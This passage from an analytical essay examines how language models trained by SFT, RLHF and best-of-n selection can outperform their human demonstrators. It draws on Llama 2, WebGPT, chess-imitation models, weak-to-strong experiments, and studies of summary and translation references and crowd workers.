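A bigger problem is that the model in the 180-example check had not yet been through RLHF, so raters' choices can't explain why its answers were competitive. Yet the team suggests that the "superior writing abilities" of language models, which it says surpass human annotators on certain tasks, are "fundamentally driven by RLHF".

Both could be true, since SFT might have made the model as good as its demonstrators and RLHF might then have made it better than them. But the check is evidence only about SFT.

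Scialom's version is harder to reconcile with the argument. He told the podcast that a model trained on human outputs can't go beyond human performance, because it will copy people's mistakes. He also said that the model was already better than the people most of the time. If that model had only been through SFT, as in the written account, it had already improved on typical human answers without RLHF. Yet when asked how much of the improvement after pretraining came from RLHF and how much from SFT, he answered "100% to RLHF", adding that SFT was necessary to get started.

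The team could have tested its claim by asking raters to compare answers from the demonstrators, the SFT model and the RLHF model to the same new prompts. It had access to all three but reported no such comparison. Its main human evaluation compared the finished models with other companies' chat models. The largest one won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost about a third. These results show how the model compared with a leading competitor, but not how either compared with a human writer.

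RLHF may still have improved the writing in ways that raters liked. When the team examined comparisons on factual questions, it found cases where both models were correct and raters had chosen Llama 2's answer for its style. Lambert gives an example of such a difference from a later family of models, Tülu 3. When asked what RLHF is, the version trained on preferences gives similar information to the SFT version, but its answer is longer and has more structure and formatting. Some of what the team calls superior writing could therefore be presentation.

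RLHF also temporarily made Llama 2 worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. The problem appeared in the third RLHF version, even though the team's sample demonstration, the poem about the elements, rhymes throughout. Until then, the team had fine-tuned each new version only on the best answers from the version before it. It solved the problem by including the best answers from all the earlier versions.

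### The two studies cited as support

The team cites two studies from early 2023 for its claim about superior writing, but only one of them involved any writing. Both tested ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and neither tested a version without RLHF, so they can't show that RLHF caused ChatGPT's results.

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared how accurately ChatGPT and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, labeled 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation and whether it supported or opposed repealing Section 230, an American internet law. A label counted as correct if it matched the one that two trained research assistants had agreed on. On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points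 higher than the crowd workers'.

ChatGPT therefore matched the trained assistants' labels better than the crowd workers did. This has little to do with writing, and if it bears on the team's argument at all, it complicates it, because labelling a tweet means reading it and making a judgement, the kind of work the team thought people could do reliably. The crowd workers agreed with each other only about 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the trained assistants. Labelling tweets is different from choosing between two answers, but the gap suggests that the reliability of human judgement depends a great deal on who is judging.

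The other study, *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* by Huang, Kwak and An (2023), is more relevant. They took 795 tweets from a dataset of implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred indirectly, and asked ChatGPT to say whether each tweet was hateful and explain why in one sentence. For 100 of the tweets, crowd workers rated either ChatGPT's explanation or a human-written one on a scale from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity, compared with 4.68 for the human-written ones. Ratings of how informative the explanations were did not differ significantly.

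The human-written "explanations" were notes from the dataset that recorded what each tweet implied. For a tweet that asked about the future of two far-right labels, the entire note was a four-word summary of the racist view behind it. ChatGPT answered in complete sentences, although in three attempts it gave three different verdicts: unclear, yes and no. Readers unsurprisingly found a full sentence clearer than a note, but this isn't good evidence that ChatGPT could write better than someone who was trying to explain the tweet.

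Another of the study's results favours the human text. The researchers took the tweets that ChatGPT hadn't recognised as hateful and asked crowd workers to rate them from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). The average was −0.41 when workers saw only the tweet, −0.52 when ChatGPT's explanation was added, and +0.29 when they saw the human note instead. The short notes changed judgements much more, perhaps partly because ChatGPT's explanations mostly repeated what workers already thought, whereas the notes pointed out a meaning they had missed. Huang and colleagues also warn that because ChatGPT's explanations are convincing, they could mislead people when its verdict is wrong.

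### From demonstrations to comparisons

The team collected 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 for every demonstration, in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as the team hired more annotators and the annotators became more efficient. They started with fairly simple prompts and moved on to more complex ones.

The team kept using its latest models to produce the answers that raters compared, to keep the reward model accurate as the language model changed. The average answer grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Harder prompts may explain some of this increase, but it could also reflect a preference among raters for longer answers.

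The switch to comparisons made sense even if the SFT model was only as good as its demonstrators. One more demonstration may not teach such a model much, but a rater's choice between two of its own answers still shows which one it should write more often. The team also says that RLHF was cheaper and faster, but gives no prices or times. The claim is plausible because reading two answers usually takes less effort than writing one.

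Raters comparing answers can choose only from what the models have written. In 35% of the team's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, so the rater could only pick the less harmful one, whereas a demonstrator could have written a safe answer. The team continued to use SFT to teach particular skills. To help the model understand time, it collected 1,000 examples tied to specific dates. They included questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, whose answer depends on when the user asks.

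## How a model can outdo the people it imitates

A model that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would only match them, so any advantage must come from something else. The model might give fewer bad answers than people do. It might use skills from pretraining, when it was trained on far more text than its demonstrators could ever write. Or a reward model might select its better answers, so that raters never see the rest.

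### Fewer slips

Suppose a demonstrator and a model write equally good answers, except that each sometimes botches one, for example by misreading the prompt. Let b be the share of prompts on which the demonstrator botches the answer, and c the share on which the model does. Assume that raters always prefer a sound answer to a botched one, and that they split evenly between two sound answers or two botched ones.

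If both slip on a share d of the prompts, then only the demonstrator slips on b − d, and the model wins all of those. Only the model slips on c − d, and it loses all of those. It wins half of the rest, so

win rate = (b − d) + ½[1 − (b − d) − (c − d)] = ½ + (b − c)/2

The d cancels, so it makes no difference whether the same prompts trip up both of them.

If the model never botches an answer and the demonstrators botch 12% of theirs, the model wins 56% of the time, which was WebGPT's win rate against its demonstrators. The model could therefore get that lead without writing better than an attentive demonstrator. This calculation assumes that raters always prefer a sound answer to a botched one, but real raters are less reliable. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, so each picks the better answer about 84% of the time under the rough model of rater noise used earlier. The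 demonstrators would then have to botch about 18% of their answers for a flawless model to reach 56%.

It is less obvious why c should be smaller than b, since SFT trains the model on the botched answers along with the sound ones. One reason is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At temperature 1, the model draws tokens with the probabilities it has learned. At any other temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

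P_τ(token) = P(token)^(1/τ) / Σ P(each possible token)^(1/τ)

Suppose many people have written the poem about the first ten elements, some of them carelessly. From their poems, the model has learned to follow carbon with nitrogen with probability 0.6, oxygen with probability 0.3 and fluorine with probability 0.1. At temperature 1, it gets this step wrong 40% of the time, just as the writers did. At temperature 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Close to temperature 0, it writes nitrogen almost every time, although the writers were much less reliable.

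Low temperature therefore works like a vote in which the most common choice wins, and such votes are accurate when people make independent mistakes. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if most of the writers had believed that oxygen comes after carbon, low temperature would make the model write oxygen every time.

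### Chess models that beat their teachers

Chess is a good test of this effect because ratings measure skill. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine programs they trained to predict the moves of human players, each at a different rating level. Every version plays above the level of the players it learned from. The team compares playing the weakest version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Mistakes that many players make don't average out. When a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

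Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) formalised this idea in a theorem and tested it in an experiment in *Transcendence*. They define transcendence as scoring higher on average than the best expert, which is harder than beating a typical one. In their idealised setting, the model has unlimited data and a randomly chosen expert answers each question. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities, so its score is the average of their scores and can't be higher than the best expert's. Transcendence becomes possible at low temperature if the most common answer is good enough, and can happen even with a single expert whose mistakes are random.

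The team trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were given only the moves and the result of each game, without the rules or a view of the board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

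At a temperature close to 0, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the weakest model, cutting the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points in the average position, but by more than five in some. The model also found the best move 30% of the time instead of 23%. The uneven gains fit the idea that a weak player mostly plays sensibly but then loses the game with a blunder.

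The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random mistakes. As this explanation predicts, they found that players' choices varied less in the data with higher cutoffs, at least in positions that came up often enough to measure. However, the pattern covers only three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is new.

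Some of the same researchers tested the conditions more directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model fine-tuned on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly, even though each expert was right about only 20% of the facts. This can happen because about 20 experts agree on the right answer to a question, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. But at temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

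The team also simulated specialists, who wrote more often about the things they knew. Even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on text from enough of them came close to perfect accuracy. A similar effect could help a chat model if its demonstrators choose their own subjects, as Meta's did when they wrote their own prompts. In the simulation, the model had much more trouble combining facts when no single specialist knew all of them. It answered 34% of those questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, but scored above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

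### From chess moves to written answers

Usually only one person answers each prompt in a set of demonstrations, so the model can't learn which answer to that prompt is most common. It has to combine what different people did with similar prompts. The same problem arose with the chess models, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that their model grouped similar positions. Combining examples this way works less well if a few people write most of the data. WebGPT's five busiest contractors supplied about half of its data, and if they shared a bad habit, there may have been too little data from other people to offset it.

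The most common next word is not always the best one. In a poem, a low temperature removes rare inspired lines along with rare mistakes. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

Some evidence suggests that the effect carries over to language. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about short Wikipedia passages. Those questions have short correct answers, so they are more like chess moves than essays. For WebGPT's longer answers, Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to help choose a temperature of 0.8. In the poem example, that temperature would raise the chance of nitrogen only from 60% to about 65%. But Nakano and colleagues report that tuning the temperature and the number of passes through the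 demonstrations closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning. A comparison with a badly tuned SFT model would have made raters' choices look more valuable than they were.

### Skill from pretraining

In Anthropic's chat test, a model without an ordinary SFT stage explained fracking when a hired writer couldn't, so it must have learned about the subject mostly from pretraining. Demonstrators write about many subjects, and their knowledge is limited. A model that has read many explanations of each subject has an advantage over them that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

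The demonstrations may then mainly teach the model what kind of answer to give. In WebGPT, for example, they taught a pretrained model the commands for a text browser, which it had never seen and so couldn't have used. Nakano and colleagues credit pretraining with much of the rest, such as understanding a page and combining several sources into an answer. Still, more demonstrations kept helping well after the model had learned the commands. Each doubling raised its reward model score by about 0.13 points, on a scale where a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% win rate.

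Zhou and colleagues (2023) named the general idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. Critics complained that "knowledge" and "format" were too vague to test. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced these terms with a measure of how much information one has to add to a pretrained model to reach a given score. They define this as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score using the model's weights. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so they looked for short programs that work. These contained compressed examples for the model to read or train on, or small sets of extra weights.

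Very little information was often enough to improve a model's performance substantially. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program that small holds far too little information to teach arithmetic, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

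Getting the best possible score took a much larger added program. One of the smaller models kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. The model's developers raised its best score from 58.4% to 82.8% with their own later training, but they had included practice problems from GSM8K, which probably explains part of the gain. Even so, later training evidently does more than choose a format.

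*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives further evidence against a purely superficial account. In its experiments, adjusting only a model's last step, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, made the model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully trained model on maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining only this step is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so the gap doesn't show that the knowledge was missing. That objection seems fair, but it also makes the hypothesis easier to defend, since almost any small change now counts as superficial.

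### Wrong examples, weak players and weak supervisors

Demonstrations teach more than format, and a model that only imitates its demonstrators picks up their errors, at least when the errors are frequent enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put realistic errors into worked solutions to GSM8K problems, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on them and gave it two attempts at each test problem. The model solved 43.6% of the problems after SFT on correct solutions, but an average of only 13.8% when every solution was corrupted.

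The team then added reinforcement learning, with a program that checked the final answers. Accuracy recovered to about 60% no matter how many of the solutions had been wrong. The researchers also tried SFT on eight tiny examples with wrong answers, such as 26 for the sum of 655 and 115. After reinforcement learning, that model solved 69.3% of problems, compared with 35% for a model that had skipped SFT. Eight correct examples of the same kind led to only 60.9%, so we shouldn't read much into the exact figures. But the model clearly needed examples to learn the layout of an answer, even if the answers in them were wrong. It then improved its arithmetic by practising on thousands of problems, so not all of its ability came from pretraining.

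Researchers have also used chess to separate the information a model holds from how it behaves. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, one model that predicts the moves of players at any of 11 rating levels. They picked out positions in which it blundered when set to imitate a weak player but found the best move when set to imitate a strong one. At both settings, simple classifiers could read chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, from its internal state with about 96% accuracy. When the team retrained only the output layer, the share of best moves at the weakest levels rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

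So a model can imitate weak players while still computing much of what it needs to play well. The positions were favourable because the model could already solve them at its strongest setting, and the retraining used the right moves as targets. Before the retraining, Maia-2 played as badly as the people it was imitating. By analogy, a language model might have learned things its demonstrators don't know and still write like them, unless its training or prompt leads it to use that knowledge.

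Good examples don't automatically add skill either. *CHSM8* (2026) fine-tuned a chess model on the games of 14 individual players, ten of them among the world's best today. The model's strength changed by at most 40 rating points. Its accuracy in predicting each player's moves also changed little, by −0.5 to +3.2 percentage points, so fine-tuning may simply have had a small effect overall.

Demonstrations that contain facts a model doesn't know can make it less accurate. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the training answers for two models to keep only claims that the pretrained model could recall consistently. The models then made up fewer facts and mostly kept their general abilities. The likely reason is that a model can learn to sound like a well-informed demonstrator without learning what the demonstrator knows.

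In the closest experiments to a strong model learning from weaker people, the teacher is a weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on the answers of one at the level of GPT-2. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the strong model recovered much of the performance gap between them, although its training rewarded it only for matching the weak model's answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up at 75%. One explanation is that the two models' knowledge differs, so the student learns from the teacher where the teacher is right and keeps some of its own correct answers where the teacher is wrong.

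A student model can outdo its teacher only while its imitation is incomplete. One explanation in the literature is that training stops before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model that good pretraining can let a student outperform its teacher, and that the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the teacher's bias. A short round of SFT on a few thousand demonstrations could therefore teach a chat model its demonstrators' format while preserving much of its own knowledge. This is a plausible account of the Llama 2 result, but the experiments in this literature mostly concern questions with right answers, and their findings may not apply to the quality of a poem or an explanation.

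### Choosing the best of many attempts

In best-of-n sampling, a judge picks the best of n answers from the same model. This pick beats another answer from that model with probability at most n/(n + 1). Suppose the model writes n + 1 answers, and one is set aside before the judge picks the best of the other n. If there are no ties, each answer is equally likely to be the best of all n + 1. The answer set aside is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the judge's pick beats it the rest of the time, which is 98.5% for n = 64. Ties lower this figure, so *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives n/(n + 1) as an upper bound.

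WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat single answers from the same SFT model 68% of the time. Noise among the raters explains some of why this figure isn't higher. If each rater picks the better of two answers 84% of the time, even always choosing the best of the 64 would win only about 83% of comparisons. Some of the 64 answers were probably also about equally good, and ties counted as half a win.

The rest comes from the reward model, which had learned from about 16,000 comparisons and predicted raters' choices imperfectly. The highest-scoring of 64 answers is often one that the reward model overrates, because an error in an answer's favor helps it come top. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in win rate, based on how often the learned and true scores disagree about which of two answers is better.

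A 68% win rate is still a large gain, about 0.75 points on WebGPT's scale. That is nearly six times what the team gained from doubling the number of demonstrations. If each further doubling had helped as much, the team would have needed roughly 50 times as many demonstrations to match it. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model won only 58% of comparisons with the SFT model, and it added little when the team combined it with best-of-64.

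Selection also needs variety. At a temperature close to 0, a model's 64 attempts would be nearly identical, leaving little to choose from. A developer using best-of-n therefore has to raise the temperature, accept more mistakes in each attempt, and rely on the reward model to filter them out.

### Would imitation alone have beaten WebGPT's demonstrators?

We can estimate the SFT model's win rate against the demonstrators from the two published win rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) multiply along a chain of comparisons. The best-of-64 answers had odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 against the demonstrators and 0.68/0.32 = 2.13 against the SFT model. The SFT model's odds against the demonstrators are then 1.27/2.13 = 0.60, which is a win rate of about 37%.

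This estimate remains an inference, because Nakano and colleagues give no direct measurement to compare it with. It isn't very sensitive to error in the two win rates. If the true figures were 59% and 65%, the estimate would be 44%, and if they were 53% and 71%, it would be 32%. It would be further off if raters valued different things in the two comparisons. The estimate is consistent with the researchers' own view that the 56% was a sign that human feedback was essential. They wouldn't expect imitation alone to exceed 50%, though they allowed that it might if the model were "less noisy" than its demonstrators.

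The slip formula also fits all these figures. Suppose that the SFT model botched 36% of its answers, the demonstrators 12% and the best-of-64 system none. The selected answers would then win 68% against the SFT model and 56% against the demonstrators, and the SFT model would win 38% against the demonstrators. Selection could therefore have produced WebGPT's whole lead by throwing out bad answers, even if the model never wrote a better answer than a careful demonstrator could. This fit isn't independent support for the estimate, since both calculations start from the same two numbers.

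### Matching the explanations to the results

A model can make fewer slips or draw on its pretraining without any raters. For example, a developer can lower the temperature without asking anyone which answers are better. Selecting the better answers does require judging them, but a program can do that where answers can be checked, as in Misra and colleagues' maths problems.

Selection is the most likely explanation for WebGPT's lead over its demonstrators, because imitation alone would have won an estimated 37% of comparisons with them. The Reddit summaries are also evidence for selection, since OpenAI's large SFT model lost to the posters despite its pretraining, while a much smaller model trained with RLHF beat them. Anthropic's chat models had both knowledge from pretraining and training on raters' choices, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

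Raters' choices can't explain the cases where an SFT model did well by itself. T5 outscored the news highlights it was trained on, perhaps because staying close to the article kept it from repeating some of their errors. OpenAI's SFT model scored below the same highlights, so SFT models don't always have this advantage.

The Llama 2 team's check of 180 examples also involved an SFT model, so the model's competitive answers must have come from fewer slips, from pretraining or from both. Transcendence is a counterexample to the team's argument that the best demonstrators set a ceiling for such a model, at least in chess and at low temperature. The team could have learned more about the cause by having the SFT model answer the same prompts at temperature 1 and at a low temperature, then comparing its answers with the demonstrators'. If the model did well only at the low temperature, the likely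 cause would be fewer slips, but pretraining would be the better explanation if it did equally well at temperature 1.

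## Were the demonstrations poor?

A model can also win comparisons because the human text is bad. The remedy depends on the cause. Careless writers need more time or closer checking. Writers who lack the skill or knowledge for a task may not do much better with extra time, so the developer has to find other writers. Some competent text, such as the highlights beside a news article, does badly because its author wrote it for another purpose, so the developer has to commission new text.

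### Time, pay and instructions

WebGPT's demonstrators worked under fairly good conditions. Nakano and colleagues paid them by the hour and gave them a video and a detailed instruction document. In a survey of contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, the vast majority said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though a significant minority found the tasks repetitive. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes, only one and a half times as long as the 10 or so needed to compare two.

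Under these conditions, the writers' lack of knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the model's 56% win rate than carelessness. The Reddit questions could be about anything, and 15 minutes isn't long to research an unfamiliar subject and explain it clearly.

Other projects give writers more reason to hurry. In a summarisation study described below, Veselovsky and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary and estimated that each would take four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. A worker who finished each summary in two minutes would earn $30 an hour.

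Published figures for commercial platforms mostly concern rating. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelance journalist who mostly rates chatbot answers, in 30-minute blocks, for the AI training platform Outlier. She earns $17 to $20 an hour on most of her projects there. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Outlier pays people what is customary in their own country, and a black market now sells European accounts, so the person who writes an answer may not be the one Outlier approved. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers complain of time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics. None of these sources measures how such conditions affect the writing.

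Some platforms do select for skill. The writers surveyed for *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) work through Toloka, which checks their professional experience and education before giving them tasks such as writing training answers for an online marketplace's chatbot. But *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls it "unrealistic and uneconomical" to expect annotators always to write well when a task needs expertise or creativity. For such tasks, Baichuan, a Chinese company that trains its own models, collects good essays and popular posts from public sources and has a model write a prompt for each one, so that each text suits its prompt, unlike many reference texts.

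### News summaries written to order

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) commissioned summaries to replace the reference texts from two standard datasets. One was the CNN and Daily Mail collection, whose highlights OpenAI's team had already found to be faulty as summaries. The other was XSum, which uses the bold opening of a BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article. A journalist doesn't need to repeat everything in the opening later on, so the remaining text may not support the summary.

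On average, raters on Mechanical Turk judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful to their articles. They judged 97% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, a 2022 OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to be faithful.

Models that imitated the references picked up some of this fault. Two models fine-tuned on such references scored 57% and 58% for faithfulness on XSum. They did better than the references themselves, as T5 had with the news highlights, but far worse than Instruct Davinci. Putting just five references in Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples lowered its score from 97% to 77%.

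The team then hired six writers from Upwork who had experience with blog posts, product descriptions and similar work, after a trial in which each candidate summarised five articles. The writers received $4 per summary and needed about 12 to 15 minutes for each, so they earned roughly $16 to $20 an hour. The team asked them to write about 50 words, as if updating the readers of a newsletter. Three of them summarised each of 100 articles, and raters on Mechanical Turk scored a sample of 100 summaries.

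| Source of the summaries | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

One article is about a £140,000 Hermès handbag. The reference begins with a "rare tote" so exclusive that shops don't stock it, and mentions Hermès only in the last line, which names two celebrity fans. The freelance writer starts with Hermès, then gives the price and says the bag is studded with rubies.

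The freelancers had a more suitable assignment than the news staff whose work they replaced, since they knew that their readers would see only the summary. They were probably not better writers, which suggests that the references' main fault was that they were written for a different purpose. The trial may also have helped by filtering out weaker freelancers.

Next, the researchers compared the freelancers' summaries with the model's directly. Six raters, including one of the summary writers, each saw the same 100 pairs without knowing which summary came from the model. Instruct Davinci tended to exceed any word limit, so to keep length from affecting the result, the researchers asked it for 25 words. Its summaries averaged 52 words, close to the freelancers' 53.

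Overall, the raters preferred summaries from the two sources equally often. But they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters leaned towards one source or the other, so the overall tie comes from averaging different preferences rather than from each rater finding the summaries equally good.

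The model copied longer passages from the articles than the freelancers did. By a standard measure, its copied passages averaged about 12 words, compared with two for the freelancers. The researchers expected the freelancers' rewording to fit more facts into the same space, but raters found their summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time. The rater who had also written summaries did so in her or his own words, yet preferred the model's summary 57% of the time. With only 100 pairs, a preference that small could easily be chance.

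This is one of the cleaner comparisons between a model and paid writers, since the summaries were equally long and the raters didn't know their source. It doesn't test whether a model can outdo the people who wrote its training examples, because Instruct Davinci had not learned from these six writers. It also doesn't show how the writers would compare with a current model, which would be far more capable.

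### When the "gold" translation was the original

Researchers often call the human translation in a dataset the "gold reference". Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, questioned that name. They took 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and five other languages from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations. They compared the references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a smaller model whose training included some of the same references.

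Two automatic scorers, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated the translations. Each uses only the source sentence and the translation to predict how people would rate it. The table shows how often each model's translation scored higher than the reference.

| Direction | ALMA, by KIWI-XXL | ALMA, by XCOMET | GPT-4, by KIWI-XXL | GPT-4, by XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 73% | 60% | 79% | 54% |
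| From English | 42% | 35% | 49% | 38% |

The difference between the two directions probably comes largely from how FLORES-200 was made. Its sentences come from English-language sites such as Wikinews, and professionals translated them into the other languages. In the "into English" test, the reference is therefore the original sentence, while the model is translating a translation back into English. The original wasn't written to follow the wording of the foreign text, so a scorer that checks for a close match will tend to score it lower.

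The study gives "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference because it leaves out the full name of the CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. The original news story had given the name one sentence earlier, when it reported that Martelly, then Haiti's president, had sworn in a new council. The Chinese translator added the full name but wrongly wrote that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time. ALMA and GPT-4 both repeated this mistake in English. Their translations match the Chinese better than the reference does, but only the reference is right about what happened in Haiti.

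For translations from English, professional translators wrote the references, and both models scored slightly below them on average, as the weak-writers explanation predicts when the writers are good. But on texts from WMT, an annual translation competition, GPT-4's average KIWI-XXL score was higher than the references' by 0.4 points from English and 2.5 points into English. So professional translations don't always score higher than a model's, at least with automatic scorers. The study's only human evaluation compared two versions of ALMA and left out the references.

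Xu and colleagues also tested whether better target texts would produce a better model. For each sentence, they scored the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's, then fine-tuned ALMA on whichever scored highest. This changed its KIWI-XXL score by only +0.5 points into English and −0.2 from English. Their new method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), also used the translation that scored lowest:

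loss = −log σ(β log P(best | source) − β log P(worst | source)) − log P(best | source)

The last term is the ordinary SFT loss on the best translation. The first works like the reward model's loss, but with the translation model's own log-probabilities in place of scores, so training makes the best translation more probable relative to the worst. CPO raised the score by 0.9 points for translation into English and 3.1 for translation from English. The scorers that picked the training examples were also used to evaluate the result, which could have exaggerated the gain. However, four bilingual raters also preferred the new model's Chinese-to-English translations, rating them 5.16 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.86 for the old model's.

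A later experiment suggests that even good human text can be a poor training target. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) describes CPO training in which the human reference was always the preferred translation. The researchers kept only sentences where the reference scored higher than an alternative, but the model still did worse on every metric than before the training. The method was more stable when the model itself wrote all the candidate translations. One possible reason is that human wording can be very different from anything the model would write, so learning to imitate it disrupts what the model already does well.

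### The Reddit summaries that beat InstructGPT

A model can lose even to weak human text. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) compared several models with Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, the same kind of human text that OpenAI's summarisation team had used. The Reddit users were unpaid and had no instructions, but GPT-3 won only 19% of comparisons with their summaries, and InstructGPT won 35%.

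The researchers then tried to improve the model with written criticism. InstructGPT summarised 100 posts, and two of the researchers wrote down what was wrong with each summary. For a post by a woman who suspected her boyfriend of lying about seeing an old flame, they wrote that the summary should mention when the visit supposedly happened, that he had already denied it, and that he had lied before. InstructGPT used the criticism to write 20 new versions of each summary, and a program selected the version closest in meaning to the criticism. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected summaries.

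The resulting model won 51% of comparisons with the Reddit users on 100 new posts. A second model, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first attempts instead, won 44%. When the two models were compared directly, the one fine-tuned on the improved summaries won 57% of the time.

These figures are rough because a single researcher ranked the summaries for all 100 posts, and the standard error on the 51% is five percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 41% to 61%. But the difference between 19% and 51% is too large to be chance. The human summaries were the same throughout, so their weakness can't explain why one model did so much better than another. OpenAI's summarisation models, which had far more training on raters' choices, had clearly beaten human summaries from the same source, although that comparison used other raters and a different selection of posts.

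The Reddit summary of the boyfriend post also shows how hard it is to tell carelessness from a difference in purpose. It says only that the poster once asked her boyfriend whether he had gone to meet a girl, thinks he lied, and wonders whether to ask again. A rater who hasn't read the post wouldn't learn about the old flame or his earlier lies, but the summary didn't need to include them on Reddit.

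### When a language model wrote the "human" answer

Some annotators now have a language model write for them. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical research abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's, then applied it to the 46 new summaries. It classified 21 of them (46%) as model-written at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a cutoff of 98%.

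The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five workers' summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which suggests that it rarely mislabelled human writing. But the sample was tiny, and workers were unusually tempted to use ChatGPT because the task was hard for people and easy for ChatGPT.

In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), 168 workers on another site, Prolific, did the same kind of task. The researchers estimated that models wrote about a third of the summaries. They then tested ways to discourage this on 720 more workers. The estimate fell from 27.6% with no restrictions to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text.

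The model-written summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried an abstract's essential information, compared with 31% for the human-written ones, but they were also much more alike. Asking workers directly not to use models lowered keyword retention by 6.2%, even among summaries that the classifier labelled human. Perhaps the classifier missed some summaries that workers in the other groups had written with a model's help.

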